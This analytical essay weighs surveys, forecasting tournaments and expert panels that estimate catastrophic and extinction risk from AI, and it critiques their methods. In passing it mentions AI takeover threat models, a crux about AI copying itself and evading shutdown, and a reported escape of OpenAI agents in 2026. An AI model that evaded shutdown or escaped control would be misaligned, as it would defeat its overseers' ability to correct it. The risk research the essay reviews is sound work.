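The other large survey came from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and wanted to know whether ordinary researchers shared their priorities. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than estimating a probability. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk.

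Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how the team sorted 3,718 of these answers by hand. The most common topics were:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |

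Existential risk ranked 16th among researchers' concerns, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. More researchers were worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about AI ending humanity. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

The 3.4% leaves out some closely related answers. The coders put 4.0% of answers under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", and a person who fears that humans will lose control of AI could easily have ended up under either. Because the coders could put one answer under several headings (the percentages in the full list add up to about 137%), the three topics together cover at most 8.4% of the answers. But the heading "existential risk" included any fear of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, so fewer than 126 people may have written specifically about extinction.

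Even on the broadest count, more than nine in ten researchers named something else. They mostly worried about what people would do with AI. One wrote that the danger was people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence. This resembles Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers, too, are more "normal" than the public debate suggests.

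### Probability and priority

The median of 5% is a probability, given by the person in the middle of the range, and the 3% is a proportion of people, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 90% chance of filling the internet with convincing lies. This researcher would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well name misinformation if asked for their biggest worry, because it is almost certain and has already begun. If every AI researcher answered this way, one survey could find a median extinction risk of 5% and another could find that nobody named existential risk as their biggest worry, and the two results would be consistent.

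Conversely, a person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand might still name it as their greatest worry, because nothing else would be as bad. So the share of people who name a danger first doesn't measure how likely they think it is.

Grace and colleagues, whose survey produced the famous 5%, also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern, and powerful AI systems gradually reducing the human role in decisions came tenth.

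Karanam's title continues "Our survey suggests not", which overstates the result. The London survey shows that existential risk is rarely a researcher's *main* concern, but it can't show that researchers are unconcerned about it, because each could name only one concern. When Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, 70% said yes, up from 49% in 2016.

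Although both results can be true, they are surprising together. If between 38% and 51% of researchers sincerely believe there is at least a one in ten chance of something like extinction, more than 8.4% might be expected to bring up anything of the kind when asked what worries them most. Most people who saw a one in ten chance of disaster would mention it before smaller concerns. Some researchers may think the danger is decades away or that dealing with it is somebody else's job. But many probably hold their estimate loosely and gave a number because a survey asked for one.

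The 2023 survey provides some support for this. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also separately analysed respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and their median for extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. This is good evidence that a few committed activists didn't produce the headline figure. But people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, which is some reason to doubt that the figure reflects expert judgment.

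O'Donovan and colleagues object to all surveys about probabilities because they think such surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. This is a fair criticism of reports that quote only the median, but less fair to the 2023 survey itself, which published the full spread of answers, from near certainty of a good outcome to near certainty of a terrible one. AI Impacts has in turn criticized the London survey, partly because only 4% of the people contacted took part, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey.

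The probabilities, however loosely people hold them, are more relevant to whether AI threatens humanity's existence, while the London survey is better evidence of what researchers think deserves attention first. A government that allocated money according to researchers' worries would spend most of it on addressing fraud, propaganda and effects on jobs, and it could do so without believing that the risk of extinction was small.

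### Familiarity and concern

Researchers may disagree about the danger because they know different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking people what they believed and how well they knew certain terms. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics.

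In the best-known result, 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement is easy to accept because it doesn't mention extinction, and a person can think that engineers should be concerned about even an unlikely accident. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, which makes the 78% figure weak evidence of the size of the risk.

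Opinions on more specific points were divided:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

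Respondents who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think that they could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected AI to develop drives of its own were more likely to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They match the two sides of the dispute between Yann LeCun, who sees no reason why a machine should seek power, and those who think almost any goal would give it a reason to.

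Those who expect machines to seek power rely on instrumental convergence, a central part of the argument for extinction. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. That conflicts with the paper's own table, in which 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, leaving 37% who knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most of these experts knew next to nothing about the concept. A third said they knew next to nothing about the alignment problem as a whole.

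The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such terms. Field takes this to mean that better explanations of the basic ideas would help, which implies that knowledge leads to concern. That may be true, but concern could also lead to knowledge, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject than people who find it silly. The correlation therefore doesn't show which group is right about the risks. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the risks also gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

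The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. A skeptic could say that safety researchers fear systems they don't fully understand, and this criticism would be about as justified as the safety researchers' own complaint that skeptics are unfamiliar with safety research.

The survey also included very few safety researchers, probably just seven, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number divided by seven, rounded to two decimal places. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship program in Cambridge, where Field also did the study. The difference between safety researchers and everyone else is probably real because it is so large (they averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics), but its exact size is unreliable.

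The survey shows that many AI researchers who dismiss the danger have never come across the argument for it. Some have weighed the argument and found it flawed, as the objections from LeCun and from Narayanan and Kapoor show.

### Leading researchers and safety specialists

Two smaller studies focused on people who had thought a lot about these questions. In one, interviewers spoke in August and September 2025 to 25 leading researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is far higher than any survey with an open question would suggest, but the interviews were about automating AI research, so the researchers already had it in mind.

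The interviews are more useful for showing where these people disagreed. They largely expected AI agents to get better at programming and mathematics, and then to go from assisting developers to working as developers on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This could be because the company researchers had seen better systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join a company trying to cause it. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for programming and research to themselves. If they are right, outside researchers will have less and less evidence on which to base their survey answers.

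In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. They gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5%, which was also the median among AI researchers in general, to 95%. Nine of them said 70% or more.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the question covered every possible cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, without mentioning AI, whereas the surveys of AI researchers asked only about AI. Given what these people work on, AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but not necessarily all of it. Several of them also distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this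 might not make the future bad.

Most people who run organizations devoted to preventing an existential catastrophe have already decided that one is likely enough to justify a career in preventing it, so their high estimates are unsurprising and can't be used to show what AI experts in general believe. Even in this group, the typical respondent thought humanity would more likely than not avoid both extinction and permanent disempowerment this century.

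The safety leaders' priorities did not follow their probability estimates in any simple way either. When asked where people working on existential risk should put more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by AI itself. Because the question was about changes to existing effort, someone could consider AI takeover the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough work.

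### Support for slowing down

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This is a policy preference, which is different from a probability estimate or a level of worry.

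In 2023 there was no such majority. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. If the two groups surveyed are at all similar, opinion has changed a lot in three years. But the surveys asked different questions. A person can feel more optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it, and a survey about "frontier" development may bring to mind a few large companies rather than the whole field.

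Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is. Someone who put the risk at 1% could support it because any risk above 0.28% is too high under Growiec and Prettner's preferred model. Even a researcher who thought extinction was impossible could support it to give schools and workers time to adjust.

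## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels estimate

Organizers of forecasting tournaments and expert panels ask participants for written reasons as well as numerical estimates, and some also offer prizes. They usually put the same questions to several groups, such as AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts). The answers show more about why people disagree than most surveys do.

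### Rewards for forecasts about 2100

Prizes for accuracy are hard to award for forecasts about 2100, and no one could pay them if humanity had gone extinct by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy arrives too slowly.

One substitute is reciprocal scoring. Each participant makes a forecast and also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and is scored on how accurate those predictions are. The hope is that someone who understands a question well also knows how other informed people see it. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the largest such tournament, there is some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about the end of the century. Another weakness is that the method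 rewards people for correctly predicting a group's opinion even when the whole group is wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

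The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
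4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results for all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within a five-year period, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

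For AI alone, Hadshar compares the superforecasters with about 30 AI experts:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). Dividing these medians suggests that, roughly, they expected one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. A plausible reason is that a hostile AI could keep hunting for survivors after the initial disaster.

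Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply exaggerate every danger. Scientists can use the record of past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but AI has no such record, so people have to rely much more on their general outlook.

The experts were an unusual sample, though. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general would have said after the same months of work.

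Estimates from the participants who best predicted other people's answers seem to favor the lower numbers. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, though that was only five experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and talk to each other a lot.

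### If AGI arrives

In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% when the same people estimated the chance of extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The comparison is loose because the later question didn't specify AI as the cause.

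The superforecasters' low figures partly reflect how unlikely they thought AGI was. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the world to a similar degree. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. For someone who now expects AGI within a few years but otherwise trusts the superforecasters, the better starting point is their 1% estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, not their overall estimate of 0.38%.

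Even the superforecasters thought the danger was worth addressing. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

The tournament offered money for persuasive arguments, but the arguments hardly persuaded anyone. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%, while the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that the experts may have become less worried because of the news.

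Some of the debates were poor. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Participants complained about arguing in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then.

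Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may instead have kept disagreeing because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. If they had weighed all the evidence impartially, they should have moved closer together. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were.

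The second finding is hard to dismiss. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Short-range results also haven't settled which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers.

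### Evidence that might change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive study, called an adversarial collaboration, in which eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not tried to work out why they disagreed. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were researchers expected to put the risk above 10%, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the organizers selected people for their disagreement, the results don't measure how common either view is.

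The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. By the end, both groups could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the growing response from governments and the public.

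The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes permanent disempowerment without a collapse.

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

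One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

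The skeptics would still respond to such evidence. They gave the finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The average change is small mainly because they thought the finding so unlikely. A person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

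The skeptics said that real demonstrations would do more to change their minds than theoretical arguments. The escape of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 is that kind of evidence, although it matches only part of the METR question. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so the same news could easily change one group's views but not the other's. Economic growth and most measures of AI's abilities would do little to change either group's views.

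### The next thousand years

Both groups were almost equally confident that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

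The two groups also gave surprisingly similar estimates for the very long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%.

If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk by 2100 would be nearly 3%, more than twenty times the 0.12% chance the skeptics gave to an existential catastrophe. The skeptics must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later, to take a milder form, or both. The agreement is real but limited, because someone can fear that AI will make people miserable centuries from now without seeing it as an urgent threat to the species.

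The two groups still disagree about whether AI will cause mass death before 2100, not only about whether it could kill the last few survivors. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics generally expected the world to change slowly and thought extinction would require many things to go wrong. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that humans wiped out large animals on most continents when they arrived. No single event before 2030 is likely to settle the disagreement. Several surprising events together might, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

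### Slow and rapid AI progress

The tournament and the collaboration both predate most of the recent progress in AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much more current because it surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median from the panel therefore doesn't show how widely the experts disagree or how unsure many of them are.

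The ninth round, or Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and is the most useful for judging catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for two versions of the year 2030. If progress is slow, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The median expert answered:

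| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thinks rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely, but even with rapid progress, half of the risk falls after 2050. This is quite different from the fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone soon after people built it, though some panelists may well hold that view.

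Both the more worried and the less worried forecasters wrote that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

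The panel thought AI was much more likely to cause a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk probably didn't come from a general tendency to play down AI's dangers.

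With rapid AI progress, the experts' median estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause this century was 15%, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

If 2% is about 30% of the total in the slow scenario, the total there is roughly 7%. Other dangers would then contribute about 5 percentage points in both scenarios, and nearly all of the difference between the scenarios would come from AI. This is rough, because medians don't have to add up. The division between AI and other causes is also less clear than the percentages make it look. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If AI helped someone design a pandemic, these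 forecasters might count the deaths as AI-related, while others might attribute them to biology.

### An overall estimate from two scenarios

A single overall estimate has to take into account how likely each scenario is. Suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. The probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is then:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%

If rapid progress had a 50% chance, the overall probability would be 6%, and if it had a 75% chance, the overall probability would be 8%. The result always lies between 2% and 10%, so someone who accepts the panel's medians can't reach a very high or negligible probability by changing only the forecast for AI progress.

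The 4% is only an illustration because the 25% is invented, and critics dispute what the panel's own question about the likelihood of such scenarios measured. Many possible futures fall between a capable assistant and a machine that beats the best humans at everything. A 75% chance of the slow scenario also looks too high given AI's mathematical successes since the survey closed.

Combining medians can also give a figure that doesn't match the typical expert's opinion. Take three imaginary experts:

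| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 5% | 26% |

As in the calculation above, the median chance of rapid progress is 25%, and the median risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. Combining these medians gives an overall risk of 4%, but the experts' own overall estimates have a median of 2.8% and a mean of nearly 10%. To get a proper overall figure, the panel would have to collect all three numbers from each expert and combine them separately for each person.

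The forecasts also don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between companies and weaker regulation, which could cause some of the extra risk. In that case, slowing progress without changing those conditions would reduce the risk by less.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave over seven billion people alive, so Wave 9's 10% is not an estimate of extinction.

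The 2022 tournament covered both catastrophe and extinction, so it gives some idea of how far the estimates differ. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. If these proportions held for Wave 9, the 10% for rapid progress would imply roughly a 2% chance of extinction, and the illustrative 4% somewhat less than 1%. But different people made the tournament forecasts four years earlier, when AI was much weaker, so the proportions may no longer hold.

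A count of deaths also misses existential catastrophes that kill few people. The median Wave 9 expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, but permanent, worldwide authoritarian rule would be an existential catastrophe, and the panel's threshold could miss it.

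Other studies use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions more than once and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are far higher than Wave 9's 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, but the two are not directly comparable. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a catastrophe in this study needed only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify.

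## How far the survey numbers can be trusted

Estimates of the risk from AI range from well under 1% to more than 50%, depending on who gives them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She criticizes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and her article also shows how easily the conditions attached to an estimate can be misreported. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, but she gives his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030".

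Data on past extinctions caused by AI can't exist, so her objection would rule out every estimate, including reassuring ones. The more specific objections are better, and the most worrying one is about wording.

### Percentages and odds

For comparison with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of known odds, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

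The first estimate, 5% or 1 in 20, was 750,000 times higher than the second. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A list of very rare events could lower people's answers, and a percentage scale could raise them because few people think of writing 0.0001%.

The lower answer isn't necessarily better. It implies that human extinction this century is fifty times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. It is also 600 times lower than the 0.004% that the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave for extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control. Most survey respondents probably had no particular number in mind and based their answers on cues in the question.

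Those respondents were members of the public, but AI researchers have much more practice with probabilities. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads its survey of researchers, gives several reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to them. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a minuscule chance. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. If thinking about other rare events makes people lower their estimates, the first group should have given the lower figure.

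The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the same sample of college graduates produced both 5% and 1 in 15 million, which is roughly what Grace finds hard to imagine. The last reason is more persuasive, although worried people also have more reason to think about the subject. Grace knew of no other experiment that had found the effect, and the institute's experiment didn't include AI researchers. If the odds format lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, their median would drop from 5% to 0.05%.

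The researchers' survey also has large wording effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. For tasks, the forecast was 17 years when respondents named the number of years until a 50% chance, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed dates.

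Some of the gap between the answers for tasks and occupations may have other causes. The occupation group first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines. But Grace and colleagues concede that if seemingly unimportant wording changes move the answers this much, even the combined answer to a single question isn't an accurate guide.

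Answers to the extinction questions varied much less with wording, with medians of 5% or 10% across four versions. But all four asked for percentages, so they couldn't have revealed the effect the institute found when it asked for odds. AI Impacts also says it can't tell how much of the 5% reflects literal extinction rather than disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. It sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, because several respondents wrote comments about other dangers.

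### Questions that assume their subject

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

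That criticism fits only one of the four extinction questions, in which people divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The other three don't mention high-level machine intelligence, so a researcher who considers it impossible can answer 0%. The median answers to those three were at least as high, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

Dietterich is more convincing when he doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to back up their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction or what the AI could do. Without those details, two people who both answer 5% may be assessing different events.

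Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. She also argues that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because a government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology relies on a guess about its dangers. She says the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

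But Grace sees little reason to think the numbers are highly reliable, and writes that urgent, more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact figures. Dietterich also wants someone to fund that analysis. They disagree about whether publishing a rough number in the meantime helps or harms.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Nobody knows what the other 85% think, and they wouldn't have to be very different to change the median. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose only 48% of the silent researchers would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be:

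0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 8.7% + 40.8% = 49.5%

That is just under half, so the median would fall below 5%. For the concern to look rare, the researchers who didn't answer would have to differ much more from those who did. The overall share would fall to a quarter only if about 19% of those who didn't answer saw a risk that high, a third of the rate among those who did. The exact median is therefore fragile, but the finding that many researchers see a risk of at least 5% is fairly robust.

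AI Impacts has some evidence that the difference is small. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have accepted or declined because of the extinction questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, after seeing at most the first three pages, the third of which mentions extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the direct extinction question had all been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

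Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave a median of 10%, so a balanced sample might have produced a higher figure. Women were also less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

Scientific American reports that some critics were suspicious of the survey because AI Impacts had received money from organizations linked to effective altruism. AI Impacts replies that it spent much of the survey money on paying respondents $50 each, to bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have taken part. That seems a reasonable answer, since a survey designed to attract worried people would have little reason to pay others to respond.

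A high response rate wouldn't correct for leaving people off the invitation list. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. She was invited, but she usually ignores requests for more work from people she doesn't know. She suspects the survey attracts junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

### A lecture at Harvard

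On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard lecture by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who led the discussion, surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Their mean risk estimate was already 50.5% before the event, far above the researchers' mean.

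Answers to another question in the study suggest that much of this gap comes from who attended. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI had improved by 2026, which may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an evening lecture with that title are an unusual group even around Harvard.

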